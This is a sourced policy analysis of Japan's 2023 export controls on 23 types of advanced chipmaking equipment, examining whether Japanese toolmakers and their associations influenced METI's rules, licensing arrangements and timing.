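# The influence of Japan's equipment makers on its chip export controls

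## What do Japan's chip equipment controls cover, and which companies do they affect?

Since 23 July 2023, Japan has required exporters to obtain a licence before shipping 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment abroad. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote the rule and issues the licences. After restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, the United States pressed Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other main toolmakers, to adopt their own controls.

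The rule affects about ten Japanese firms, according to the Taipei Times (2023). China accounted for 33% of Japanese equipment sales in fiscal 2021, more than any other foreign market, according to a reporter quoted in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). The firms therefore had a motive to seek narrow or delayed controls. It is harder to tell whether they and their associations changed what METI controlled or when, and much of the answer depends on technical definitions and licensing procedure.

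### How a chip is made, and who sells the tools

Chipmakers build circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine lays down a film of metal, insulator or silicon (deposition). Another coats the film with a light-sensitive liquid, the resist. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern onto the resist through a plate called a mask, and developing washes part of the resist away. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Between these steps, other machines clean the wafer or heat it to improve the films (annealing), and inspection tools check wafers and masks for defects. A flaw in a mask is especially damaging because the scanner prints it on chip after chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells scanners that use it.

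Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, sells machines for several of these steps: coating and developing resist, deposition, and etching. Screen Holdings specialises in wet cleaning machines that treat one wafer at a time. Lasertec makes the instruments that inspect EUV masks. Nikon makes immersion scanners, which use a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* (Bangkok Post, 2023) named Screen, Lasertec and Nikon as suppliers of equipment on METI's list. Smaller producers such as Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition furnaces, work in the same fields.

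### The 23 items

The official outline, METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), sorts the equipment by process.

| Process | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium; machines that coat EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coater-developers for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks |
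| Cleaning | 3 | Vacuum cleaning tools; certain single-wafer wet cleaners |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional transistors and for deep, narrow holes |
| Annealing | 1 | Vacuum heat treatment that removes voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | EUV mask inspection |

The number of controlled items is a poor measure of the burden on any one company. Five of the 23 concern EUV masks, their covers or EUV resist. Japanese firms had little Chinese business to lose on tools that serve only EUV scanners, because the Dutch government had not licensed ASML to sell those scanners to China when Japan wrote its rule. They had more to lose on immersion scanners and deposition machines, which Chinese factories already used.

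Each entry describes what a machine can do. None refers to a generation of chips. The draft entry for scanners, in the English version by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, applies to machines with a light source of 193 nanometres or more for which

wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. The result of the calculation approximates the finest line the scanner can print, in nanometres. A scanner using 193-nanometre light is controlled once its aperture reaches about 1.07. Dry scanners at this wavelength are not covered, because a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 has a result of about 36, so exporting it requires a licence.

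A threshold of this kind cannot cleanly separate advanced chips from legacy chips, which are made with older processes, because the same machine may make both. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-profit body through which exporters advise METI, raised this point in its comments on the draft, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023). CISTEC understood that METI had limited the list to advanced production as far as possible, but noted that some of the tools also make low-end chips.

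Japan's list of deposition equipment was longer than the American one. According to CISTEC's summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a single Japanese entry covered at least about 95% of the deposition equipment that the United States had listed in October 2022. The other ten deposition entries had no counterpart in that American category. The longer list does not make Japan's controls stricter, because the United States had also adopted an end-use control, which depends on what goods are for and so restricted unlisted equipment bound for advanced chip factories in China. Japan relied on a list control, which applies only to goods that meet a published specification.

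The rule also covers dedicated parts and accessories, the technology needed to design or make the machines, and the software for using most of them. Parts matter commercially because toolmakers service machines for years after the sale.

METI has since revised the specifications in seven of the 23 entries, with effect from 8 September 2024, according to its slides, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024). In *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, Hamamoto (2026) found no newly promulgated change to the 23-item rule as of 6 November 2026, though METI had opened comment on a further package of list changes in October.

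### Law, ordinance and circular

Japan controls chip equipment exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires a licence to export listed goods (Article 48) or transfer listed technology (Article 25). According to METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025), cabinet orders list the broad categories, and a ministerial ordinance sets the functions and specifications that bring a product under control. Goods below those specifications may still need a licence under the catch-all control, which applies to unlisted goods when there is concern about military use. A company that ships controlled goods without a licence risks a fine of up to one billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, and its staff risk up to ten years in prison.

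The cabinet order already had a category for equipment that makes and tests semiconductors, so in 2023 METI only had to amend its own ordinance. Nakagawa and colleagues count an increase from 10 to 33 controlled equipment types. Neither parliament nor the Cabinet had to approve the change, whereas revising the cabinet order requires a Cabinet decision, like the one METI (2025) announced on 11 November 2025. A company that wanted to influence a particular threshold in 2023 therefore probably had to persuade mainly officials in one ministry.

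The circular, which ranks below the ordinance, contains METI's published instructions on what terms mean and how licensing works. Its definitions can change what a control covers. One cleaning entry in the ordinance concerns single-wafer wet cleaners that dry the wafer after "surface modification". The accompanying circular, METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), defines that phrase as silylation, a chemical treatment that makes the surface repel water so that fine structures survive drying. A wet cleaner without that function falls outside the entry, which significantly limits the control's effect on a company such as Screen. The circular also exempts certain pre-treatment tools that clean by physical means with inert gas, and tools designed to strip resist.

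Other definitions broaden the controls. The circular's definition of "dry etching" covers etching by ions and by radicals (highly reactive atoms or molecules), whether or not the reactions run in sequence. For one type of etching tool, the ordinance refers to selectivity, which is how much faster the tool removes silicon germanium than silicon, and the circular specifies a test material with at least 30% germanium. Selectivity tends to rise with germanium content, so the choice of test material can determine whether a machine needs a licence.

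METI can also change licensing by circular, without amending the ordinance. In March 2023, it brought three items exported to South Korea back under a wider type of licence through its *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023).

### From draft to entry into force

METI begins the formal procedure by publishing a draft for about 30 days of public comment. For the chip equipment rule, the comment period ran from 31 March to 29 April 2023, and anyone could respond through the government's website, by email or by post, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. METI then finalizes the text and promulgates it as law, and the rule takes effect at a later date. The ministry also publishes replies to the comments. For a 2025 revision of the catch-all control, it did so on the day of promulgation, according to CISTEC's *補完的輸出規制の見直しに関する政省令等の公布及びパブリックコメント募集結果について*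 (2025).

Exporters use the time between a rule's promulgation and its entry into force to classify their products and apply for licences. This period is usually two months for list revisions, but METI can extend it. A revision of November 2025 had three months, and CISTEC's *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について* (2025) suggests that the ministry wanted to spare companies a start date over the New Year holidays. The revised catch-all control had six months. METI kept to the usual two months for the 23 items, promulgating the rule on 23 May 2023 for a start on 23 July, so any delay that companies won came before promulgation.

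### Bulk and individual licences

No country's name appears in the 23 entries. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister at the time, said the controls "apply to all regions and are not meant to target any one country", the Taipei Times reported. This is true of the licence requirement, since a Japanese firm needs permission to send a listed machine to Texas just as it does to Shanghai, but the way it gets permission differs between the two destinations.

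An individual licence covers one contract. METI aims to decide within 90 days of an application, but it does not count the time an exporter spends correcting documents. A bulk licence covers many shipments over a period, and METI offers it to exporters that run adequate internal controls. Three kinds of bulk licence matter for chip equipment:

- The general bulk licence covers less sensitive goods going to "Group A", the countries whose export controls Japan trusts most.
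- The special general bulk licence also extends to other destinations, on condition that the exporter has a compliance programme.
- The specific bulk licence covers repeat exports to one established customer.

The circular assigns these licences by destination.

| Destination | Bulk licence available for the 23 items |
|---|---|
| Group A, including the United States | General or special general |
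| Other favoured destinations, such as Taiwan and Singapore | Special general |
| China and most other countries | Specific only |
| Thirteen countries, including Russia and North Korea | None |

The first two rows together cover 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, METI started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, then removed Russia and Japan and added Taiwan and Singapore. This group contains the main centres of advanced chipmaking outside China, so Japanese suppliers could keep serving customers there with little extra paperwork.

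Nishimura said that exporters would need individual licences for the remaining countries, about 160 including China. He added that this was not an embargo and that METI could approve sales where it saw no risk of military use. The circular is slightly less strict than he described. Nakagawa and colleagues place China in the group for which a specific bulk licence is possible, and Baker McKenzie read the draft the same way. An exporter with a long-standing Chinese customer could therefore apply for one, though METI did not have to grant it. The ministry's head office handles applications for individual licences to this group, while regional bureaus handle those for the most trusted destinations.

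METI created this licensing arrangement before it added the 23 items. Its October 2022 slides, *通達改正（令和４年）* (2022), show that the ministry created the destination group that now includes China and excluded that group from the special general bulk licence, at first for a single type of lithography equipment. In 2023 it added the new items to the same row of the table. The licensing structure was therefore in place before anyone could comment on the 2023 draft. Companies may have discussed it privately with officials before then, but the slides don't show whether they did.

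Japan controls transfers of technology for designing or manufacturing the listed equipment more tightly than exports of the equipment itself. Only the specific bulk licence is available for these transfers, even to the United States. This affects any Japanese toolmaker that shares designs with a foreign subsidiary or development partner.

### The ministry and the associations

METI decides on export licences, but it also directs industrial policy and subsidises chip production in Japan, so its officials have their own reasons to keep equipment makers profitable. A lenient rule alone is therefore weak evidence of lobbying.

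Three organisations speak for companies in different ways. The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) is the toolmakers' trade association. Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, represents large companies across all industries, so chip equipment is one of its many concerns. CISTEC works only on export controls, and its committees draw on compliance staff from exporting firms.

The companies were in touch with METI before the comment period began. When METI published its draft on 31 March 2023, Nishimura said that the ministry had been communicating with them and had heard that the effect on their business would be limited, according to CISTEC's account of the press conference. His remark suggests that the firms found the draft acceptable, but it does not show whether they had already obtained changes to it or had simply learned that the rule would affect them less than they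 feared.

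## How do equipment makers reach the officials who write the rules?

Japan's toolmakers reach METI through intermediaries that leave a public record: an advisory subcommittee, CISTEC's committees of exporters, and trade associations that write to the ministry. Companies also talk to officials directly, as Nishimura acknowledged in March 2023, but neither side publishes what they discuss. Outsiders can therefore follow requests about wording and procedure fairly well, but can see very little of how METI chose which tools to control.

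### The advisory subcommittee

METI takes outside advice on export controls from a subcommittee of the Industrial Structure Council, its standing advisory body. Most members are academics. The subcommittee's interim report of June 2021 lists 15 people, only one of whom worked for a company, Toshiba. A later list from METI has a Hitachi executive instead, and METI's most recent one has a Sony executive. Of the three companies, Hitachi is closest to the equipment industry, since its subsidiary Hitachi High-Tech makes chip tools. Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon and Lasertec do not appear on any of these lists.

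Industry bodies once had more formal standing. When METI set up the subcommittee in 2016, its 17 full members included the chair of a Keidanren committee and a Fujitsu executive who represented CISTEC. By 2021 CISTEC was only an observer, and Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry later became observers too. The demotion probably made little difference to them. According to CISTEC, observers could speak on the same terms as members in the round of meetings that began in November 2023.

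It is much harder to find out what anyone said. CISTEC explained at the time that METI closed the five meetings of 2019 to the public because the subject was sensitive and it wanted a frank exchange. METI's *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会（第13回） 議事要旨* (2021), the official record of the two-hour meeting of 9 June 2021, names 14 members, five observers and five senior officials. Its two lines on the discussion record only that the secretariat explained the draft of that year's report and that the meeting ended after members had discussed it. METI published the report the next day.

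Exporters have also sought talks with METI outside the subcommittee's meetings. In November 2019 CISTEC and four trade bodies told METI that they understood why the sessions were closed. They asked officials to share their thinking with industry in parallel and bring the results into the subcommittee's discussions, as METI had done before the legal revisions of 2009 and 2017. The subcommittee had also urged the government to exchange views with industry, according to METI's *Interim Report (Overview)* (2019). These parallel talks, which have no minutes, probably matter more to a toolmaker than a seat on the subcommittee.

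### CISTEC's committees

Most of the documented contact takes place at CISTEC. Its member companies staff two divisions, nine expert committees and 24 subcommittees, which together hold more than 300 meetings a year, according to CISTEC's calendar for 2025–26. One subcommittee deals with chip equipment and materials. It met seven times in that fiscal year and spent most of its time on compliance aids, such as the forms exporters use to check a product against the list. In October 2025 its members also heard a report on comments submitted during a public consultation. In February 2026 Screen and Ulvac, another toolmaker, gave talks about on-site inspections.

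METI officials attend many CISTEC meetings as guests, and some sessions are working discussions. In January 2026 the ministry and one subcommittee discussed problems that the revised catch-all control had caused for companies.

Each year, METI also asks the committees to review proposals that other governments make to the international control regimes, according to CISTEC's *2021年度 安全保障輸出管理調査報告書 貨物・技術編* (2022). The electronics committee handles the part of the Wassenaar list that covers its field. Companies can thus comment on a possible control long before METI drafts a Japanese rule. However, the 23 items on the 2023 list did not come from a Wassenaar agreement, so this practice is not evidence that toolmakers saw that list early.

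The same report sets out what the committees asked METI for and what became of it. These are some of the entries:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lighter licensing for machine tools going to Croatia and Mexico | METI reclassified both countries in November 2021 |
| Control only agitators designed for listed equipment, not any agitator used with it | METI changed the ordinance in December 2021 |
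| Let exporters of machine tools fitted with relocation detectors seek consent after an unapproved resale, instead of reporting a violation | METI changed the procedure in February 2022 |
| Exempt small quantities of deuterium compounds used in drugs and testing | METI sent questions, and the committee began reworking the request |

METI accepts many requests of this kind, but they are a weak measure of industry's power because much of this work is routine legal upkeep that suits both sides. Several requests only match Japanese wording to an international text that the government had already agreed to. At least one would have widened a control. The materials committee pointed out that Japan's entry on wave-absorbing materials covered less than the Wassenaar entry and asked METI to extend it.

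The results are more mixed on larger matters. Exporters' associations and Keidanren had pressed METI for years to replace Japan's own numbering of controlled goods with the European Union's. By March 2022 the ministry had agreed to produce a table matching the two systems and to accept applications under EU numbers, but it kept the Japanese system.

### Pumps, valves and spare parts

The clearest concession to the chip equipment trade before 2022 concerned pumps and valves. Japan controls exports of certain types because they could help make weapons of mass destruction. Chip plants use the same parts to control the flow of chemicals, so exporters needed licences for many routine shipments. By 2021 pumps and valves made up a large share of the licences that METI's head office examined, along with machine tools and defence equipment.

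In its June 2021 report, the subcommittee said that many of these pumps and valves went to chipmaking and that METI's past case reviews had shown almost no risk of diversion. It also cited the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act's principle that controls should be the minimum necessary. It recommended that exporters be allowed to use the special general bulk licence for such shipments, even to countries outside the relevant international regimes, provided they checked each transaction themselves. According to METI's chronology, the ministry then put a revised circular out for public comment and brought it into force on 18 November 2021, just over five months after the recommendation.

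METI's summary of the revision sets out the terms. Exporters could now use the special general bulk licence for pumps and valves bound for chip production in China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and other places. In return, they had to:

- notify METI of the destination, buyer, end user and purpose before the first shipment to a customer, and then wait 14 days, during which the ministry could withdraw the licence for that export;
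- obtain a pledge from the end user about how it would use the goods, with a requirement of prior consent for re-export;
- report their shipments to METI twice a year.

Once the 14 days had passed without objection, later shipments to the same customer needed no new notice. Exporters could not sell from stock held abroad, because METI wanted to know the end user at the time of export. The ministry also relaxed the requirements of the specific bulk licence for other chip-plant parts, including heat exchangers and pressure gauges. Exporters now needed three licences in a year, rather than six, to show a continuing relationship with a customer.

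This was real relief, and it extended to China, although METI later ruled out the same licence there for the 23 items. But the case shows little about what happens when companies and officials disagree, because METI's own files supported the change and its examiners stood to save time. It is also unclear who first asked for the change. The subcommittee's report does not attribute the idea to anyone, and METI's chronology begins with the recommendation. CISTEC had an observer on the subcommittee, so an industry request is plausible, but these sources do not document one.

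CISTEC's request on spare parts is better documented. CISTEC has published the letter that its chip equipment and materials subcommittee sent in January 2019 to the heads of METI's export control and licence examination divisions, with copies to six named officials. Koji Hirota signed it as the subcommittee's chair. He now heads export control at Nissin Ion Equipment, a toolmaker, according to the programme for a CISTEC training day, *2025年度 安全保障貿易管理分野別研修会*.

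The problem arose from how Japan treats parts inside machines. Under what exporters call the 10% rule, a machine containing a listed part can still count as unlisted, and ship without a licence, if the part is only a minor element of it. But a replacement for that part is shipped separately and needs a licence. METI offered a specific bulk licence for repairs, but only if the original machine had been exported under a licence. The subcommittee complained that hardly any real transactions met this condition. It added that the problem was growing because international agreements had relaxed the specifications for chip equipment, so more machines were no longer listed.

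The subcommittee wanted METI to change a few words so that the repair licence would cover parts for any machine exported from Japan, regardless of whether the machine had needed a licence or which company had shipped it. It argued that the change would not weaken security because METI would still review the end user's pledge.

METI granted much of this almost three years later, in the revision of November 2021. It extended the repair licence to parts for machines that had been exported without a licence under the 10% rule. The revision did not cover every machine exported from Japan, and it required copies of the machine's export declaration and of the internal screening records for that export. A firm that had not exported the machine would probably struggle to produce these, so the request to let other firms export the parts seems to have gone largely unmet. The subcommittee had also asked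 for a similar change to the rules for individual licences, which does not appear in METI's summary. The ministry said that it wanted the system to fit the way companies actually export, and did not mention CISTEC. The evidence for influence is therefore the close match between the letter and the new rule.

### Trade associations and direct contact

SEAJ is the body that toolmakers control most directly. According to its 2021 guide, large equipment makers founded it in 1985, and it compiles market statistics, runs seminars and promotes technical standards. SEAJ's *Directors As of May 15, 2025* (2025) lists Toshiki Kawai, the president of Tokyo Electron, as chair of the board, alongside executives from Screen, Canon, Ebara, Advantest and Hitachi High-Tech. Screen also takes part in CISTEC's chip equipment subcommittee. The largest firms can therefore raise commercial concerns through SEAJ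 and technical ones through CISTEC.

Keidanren's visible role in export control is mostly to back joint papers. In CISTEC's *Regarding China's Draft Export Control Act (Request)* (2017), six bodies asked METI for help over a Chinese bill, and Keidanren approved the request but did not sign it. By August 2020 it was signing such papers itself, and ten Japanese bodies joined American and European associations in commenting on a later draft of the bill. CISTEC (2020) explained that it writes these opinions and negotiates the text with each co-signatory. Keidanren thus lends its standing to positions that export control specialists have drafted. None of these papers concerns chip equipment or indicates what Keidanren told METI about the 23 items.

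The Japan Foreign Trade Council, which represents trading companies, sends METI a list of requests every year. In *2020年度 安全保障貿易管理に関する要望* (2020), the council asked for, among other things, a table matching American control numbers to Japanese ones. It also asked for a four-month limit on the diplomatic checks that precede licences for nuclear-related parts, because it said these checks could take more than half a year.

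Individual companies meet METI when they apply for licences or when the ministry inspects them. In 2021 the subcommittee called for a way to also share METI's assessments with exporters in advance, covering particular end users and technologies likely to become more sensitive. It wanted this done without exposing intelligence sources or inviting interference from other countries. Toolmakers briefed this way would learn of new controls privately and have a chance to respond before METI published anything.

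Japan has no public register of lobbying, so companies do not have to disclose their meetings with officials. Personnel ties are equally hard to trace. METI's lists of subcommittee members and observers and SEAJ's list of directors give current posts but not earlier careers, so they do not show whether anyone listed is a former METI official.

Tokyo Electron's lobbying is easier to see in Washington than in Tokyo because the United States requires disclosure. Girard's *Lobbying Report* (2025), a filing for the first quarter of 2025, lists export controls among the issues that the lobbyist Jamison Girard raised for Tokyo Electron's American holding company. It reports contacts on that issue with the Senate, the House of Representatives, the National Security Council and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls. Girard, a former congressional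 aide, also lobbied Congress on chip subsidies and tax credits. The filing shows that Tokyo Electron had access to the officials who press Japan for tighter rules, but it does not state what the company asked them to do. It also dates from almost two years after Japan adopted the 23 items.

### What the industry wanted before 2022

SEAJ had put its views to the same US agency in November 2020, when the Commerce Department was consulting on possible controls on "foundational" technologies, meaning established ones on which many industries depend. In SEAJ's *Public comment on ANPRM* (2020), the association's chief executive director, Kiyoshi Watanabe, argued that controls on chip equipment should apply only to tools designed directly for making military products and to technology used for military purposes. He wrote that most chips made with the newest processes of the time, 7 and 5 nanometres,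 went only into smartphones and other consumer goods. He also opposed controls on technology that other countries had already developed and put to use, because buyers could still get it elsewhere.

If the United States did add controls, SEAJ wanted it to limit them to cases such as exports to embargoed countries, define the goods clearly and exempt allies, including Japan. It also asked the United States to consult allied governments first.

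The 2023 rule went against SEAJ's main point in this letter, because METI controlled tools for making advanced commercial chips without requiring any sign of military use. The rule was closer to SEAJ's preference for clear definitions and light treatment of allies, but governments have their own reasons to want both.

The day after SEAJ sent its letter, CISTEC and nine associations, including Keidanren but not SEAJ, wrote to METI about foreign laws that apply inside Japan. Most of their request concerned China's new export control law, due to take effect on 1 December 2020. They feared that Japanese firms would need Beijing's permission to re-export products containing Chinese parts, and they objected to the law's clauses on retaliation and on the liability of foreigners. Associations in Japan, the United States and Europe had asked for a preparation period measured in years, but Beijing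 had allowed just over 40 days.

The associations' complaint about the United States was closer to the toolmakers' business. That year Washington had extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, to cover sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Japanese firms had to break off transactions without warning. The associations called the rule hard to understand and pointed out that Washington could apply it at any time to other Chinese buyers on the same US blacklist as Huawei. They said they could appreciate American concerns but warned that repeated use of the rule might lead companies to avoid American products. They wanted METI to negotiate with Washington to restrain what they saw as the rule's excessive reach.

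According to the subcommittee's later summary, METI's minister at the time, Hiroshi Kajiyama, told companies that same month to examine their supply chains and apply for licences where necessary, but not to hold back more than export controls required. He said METI would intervene if anyone put unjustified pressure on them to cut supply chains. This is close to what the associations had asked for, but the summary does not link the statement to their letter, and the minister may have already planned it.

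In its June 2021 report, the subcommittee applied the same worry about sudden foreign rules to Japan's own choices. It argued that the Wassenaar Arrangement could not keep up with technologies such as artificial intelligence and advanced chips, because members found it hard to agree on new controls and each could decide for itself what to license. It also warned that if Japan acted alone, foreign competitors could sell equivalent goods and the control would achieve little. Other governments might also respond with their own measures, making it harder for companies to plan.

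The subcommittee therefore recommended that Japan form small groups for particular technologies with other countries that had the technology and shared the same policy aims. Each group would apply common rules and later propose them to the wider regimes. The subcommittee advised caution about purely national controls, but said that Japan should not rule them out entirely if technology or the international situation changed quickly.

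This advice suited toolmakers, who would lose less if their foreign rivals faced the same limits. It also suited METI's diplomacy. The subcommittee cited calls from Washington and Brussels for closer coordination among like-minded countries, so the idea could have gained support without industry lobbying. When METI published its draft list of 23 items in 2023, CISTEC welcomed it as a first step towards the small-group approach that the subcommittee had recommended.

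## Did the industry shape or slow the draft published in March 2023?

The dates give little support to the claim that equipment makers slowed the first round of controls. METI published its draft nine weeks after Japan, the United States and the Netherlands reportedly reached a deal, and then kept to its normal timetable. The evidence that the companies shaped the draft's content is more mixed. Several features of the draft suited them, and METI had been consulting them since at least November 2022. But the draft did not include CISTEC's main request, a published list of buyers of concern.

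### From the US request to the reported deal

The US controls of 7 October 2022 already applied to some Japanese exports through the foreign direct product rule, but Washington also wanted its allies to adopt their own controls. On 27 October Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, said the allies all knew that "we're expecting them to cover likewise", according to TechNode's *US urges allies to join chip curbs against China* (2022). By then Japanese officials had begun discussing the request privately.

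METI consulted companies early. In November 2022 Yasutoshi Nishimura said that the ministry was in contact with Washington and was "holding hearings with domestic companies based on that", the South China Morning Post reported. Officials were then considering which US restrictions Japan could copy, so companies had a chance to argue about coverage at least four months before METI published the draft. There is no public record of what they said. On 4 November Nishimura declined to give details of the talks with Washington because they were diplomatic exchanges, according to METI's transcript.

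On 8 December SEAJ briefed its members on the US rules. The speaker was Yoshihide Ito, a partner in the Washington office of the law firm Mayer Brown. His slides, *米国の対中国輸出管理強化について* (2022), deal with complying with American law, not with influencing Japanese law. They also show what toolmakers might have faced if METI had copied the American approach. The US end-use control applied to any item subject to US export rules, listed or not, if the exporter knew it would help make certain chips in China:

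- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below.

For some equipment and materials, exporters needed a licence even when they did not know what the factory made. US officials would normally refuse these applications, but they would consider sales to advanced factories in China case by case if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country such as Japan.

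The day after the briefing, Nishimura spoke by telephone with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. METI's *Minister Nishimura Holds a Teleconference with H.E. Ms. Gina M. Raimondo* (2022) lists export control cooperation among the topics. Choi's *US Requests Japan to Join Semiconductor Export Restrictions Against China* cites a report in the newspaper Sankei Shimbun that Raimondo had asked Japan to align its controls with the American ones. On 12 December the White House confirmed that it was talking to Japan and the Netherlands. According to Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022), Bloomberg had just reported that both countries had agreed in principle to join the American controls.

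Nishimura visited the United States in early January and called closer cooperation on export control "absolutely imperative", according to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese official signals that Tokyo will join US in chip ban*. On 27 January several Western news organisations reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to limit sales of chip equipment. The governments did not announce the deal or its terms because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、米日オランダ合意* (2023). Four days later Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, nearly confirmed the deal, saying "We can't talk about the deal right now", according to Arab News' *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (2023).

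As late as 14 February, Nishimura said Japan had not decided on any stricter controls. This secrecy makes it impossible to tell when METI settled the list. But on 31 March he said allies and partner countries had already shown some understanding of the measure's "concept and contents". METI had evidently discussed the substance with foreign governments before the comment period opened, which left it less freedom to change the list afterwards.

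### What companies and SEAJ said in public

In these months Japanese toolmakers spoke publicly about the US controls mostly when they reported results or forecasts. In November 2022 Tokyo Electron cut its sales forecast for the six months to March 2023 by more than 25%. Its president, Toshiki Kawai, attributed about half of the estimated 250 billion yen reduction to the US sanctions, Asia Times reported. When Reuters asked the company in December about Japan adopting similar curbs, a spokesperson said it was in no position to respond because the matter concerned each country's regulations. China was then Tokyo Electron's largest market, with 26% of its equipment sales.

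SEAJ's *Market Forecast Report* (2023), released on 12 January, predicted that sales of Japanese-made chip equipment would fall by 5% in fiscal 2023, to 3.5 trillion yen, and then grow by 20%. The association pointed to the US controls and to weak spending by memory chip makers. At the accompanying press event, it called the effects of the US rules unavoidable and said it expected a large drop in shipments to China. China had been taking nearly 30% of front-end equipment, the tools that process wafers, according to Gas Review's *SEAJ Forecasts Decrease by 6.6% in Domestic Equipment Production*.

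On 9 February, less than two weeks after the reported deal, Tokyo Electron raised its operating profit forecast by 6%, to 580 billion yen. Hiroshi Kawamoto, its general manager of finance, said the company had no plans to shrink its operations in China. "We deal in more than just cutting-edge equipment", he said, according to Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Hikes Outlook Despite China Chip Sanctions* (2023). Lasertec lowered its order forecast around the same time but expected postponed orders to return.

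In these statements, no company opposes a Japanese control or asks for more time. This is weak evidence that the companies accepted the plan, because listed firms have reason to reassure their shareholders, and companies that need METI's licences have reason not to criticise the ministry in public.

SEAJ's next forecast, published on 6 July 2023, is more informative. It came out 17 days before the Japanese rule took effect, and by then Kawai chaired the association. SEAJ now expected sales to fall by 23% in fiscal 2023, to 3.02 trillion yen. The July edition of SEAJ's *Market Forecast Report* (2023) again attributes the fall to the US restrictions and the memory slump, and it does not mention Japan's own controls. If toolmakers had expected the Japanese rule to cost them much more than the American one already had, this was an obvious place to say so. DigiTimes had reported in June that Chinese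 chipmakers had begun ordering more Japanese equipment for lower-end chips.

### What Nishimura said about the effect on companies

Nishimura repeatedly said that companies were not reporting serious harm, but his earlier remarks concerned the US rules. On 13 December 2022 he said METI was checking the impact of the chip curbs with Japanese companies and was not hearing of anything major, according to investingLive's *Japan's Nishimura will take appropriate measures on chip-related export curbs* (2022). On 14 February he said METI had held hearings on the tighter US regulations and no company had reported a significant direct impact, according to METI's transcript. He was referring to Japan's draft only on 31 March, when he said the overall effect on domestic companies would be limited.

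The earlier assurances are hard to reconcile with the losses that Kawai had described in November. The word "direct" may explain the difference. Kawamoto said in February that American toolmakers could not ship to Chinese customers, and that this had hindered production in China. A factory needs tools from many suppliers, so one that cannot get American machines may also postpone its Japanese orders, even if no rule forbids those orders. Nishimura also had a political reason to play down the damage. At the February press conference, a reporter suggested that joining the US strategy would harm Japan, as the bilateral chip agreement of the 1980s had. Nishimura answered by describing 1.3 trillion yen of support for the domestic chip industry and a policy of working with the United States and Europe on advanced chips.

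Nishimura also described the talks with allies and the talks with companies differently. Japan had exchanged opinions with its allies about the measure itself and was introducing what it considered necessary "in light of the opinions exchanged", according to METI. He mentioned companies only to report how much the measure would affect them. The company hearings could have covered more, since a firm asked about a control's effect can easily suggest how to narrow it. But Nishimura never said that METI had changed anything at a company's request.

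### What CISTEC asked for in January 2023

CISTEC gave the most detailed public account of what exporters wanted in this period. On 1 December 2022, METI and the US Commerce Department jointly invited comments on how the two countries should cooperate on export controls. CISTEC's Japanese response is dated 13 January 2023, and its English version, *Public Comments Regarding Areas and Priorities for U.S. and Japan Export Control* (2023), is dated 17 January. The comments came about a month after Bloomberg reported Japan's agreement in principle and before the reported three-country deal. They could perhaps still have affected the design of the controls, though it was late to change Japan's decision to join.

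CISTEC mainly wanted to change the method of control, and did not argue against controls themselves. It called the October measures sudden and confusing, but thought they were probably meant to help prevent a crisis over Taiwan. It even urged Japan to introduce a kind of control the country lacked, on goods that could contribute to human rights abuses.

CISTEC most clearly preferred end-user controls. Under the US end-use control, exporters had to find out what their customers' factories made. CISTEC doubted that they could do this for each building, or that Chinese customers would cooperate, yet a mistake could bring severe penalties. It thought governments should use their intelligence services to identify dangerous buyers and publish the names. It did not think Japan should adopt the whole Entity List, the US blacklist, but it thought the two governments could agree on buyers that worried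 them both. A company that refused a Chinese order could then point to a Japanese rule and expect the Japanese government's protection if Beijing objected. CISTEC would have kept end-use controls as a supplement, for start-ups and other little-known buyers.

On the choice of goods, CISTEC accepted that the countries holding a technology might have to act without a wider international agreement. It asked for specifications that were clear but not so detailed that exporters would struggle to classify their products. It warned that restricting technology already in use would considerably affect companies' profits, and asked governments to listen carefully to industry and help create alternative demand. It also suggested that officials look for technologies that were chokepoints for the countries of concern.

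CISTEC also wanted Washington to exempt countries with similar controls from the foreign direct product rule. Even companies the rule did not cover had to spend time establishing that it did not apply to them. They feared that the United States might accuse them of "backfilling", or taking sales that American companies had given up, even when their exports were legal. CISTEC therefore preferred that home governments regulate their own exporters.

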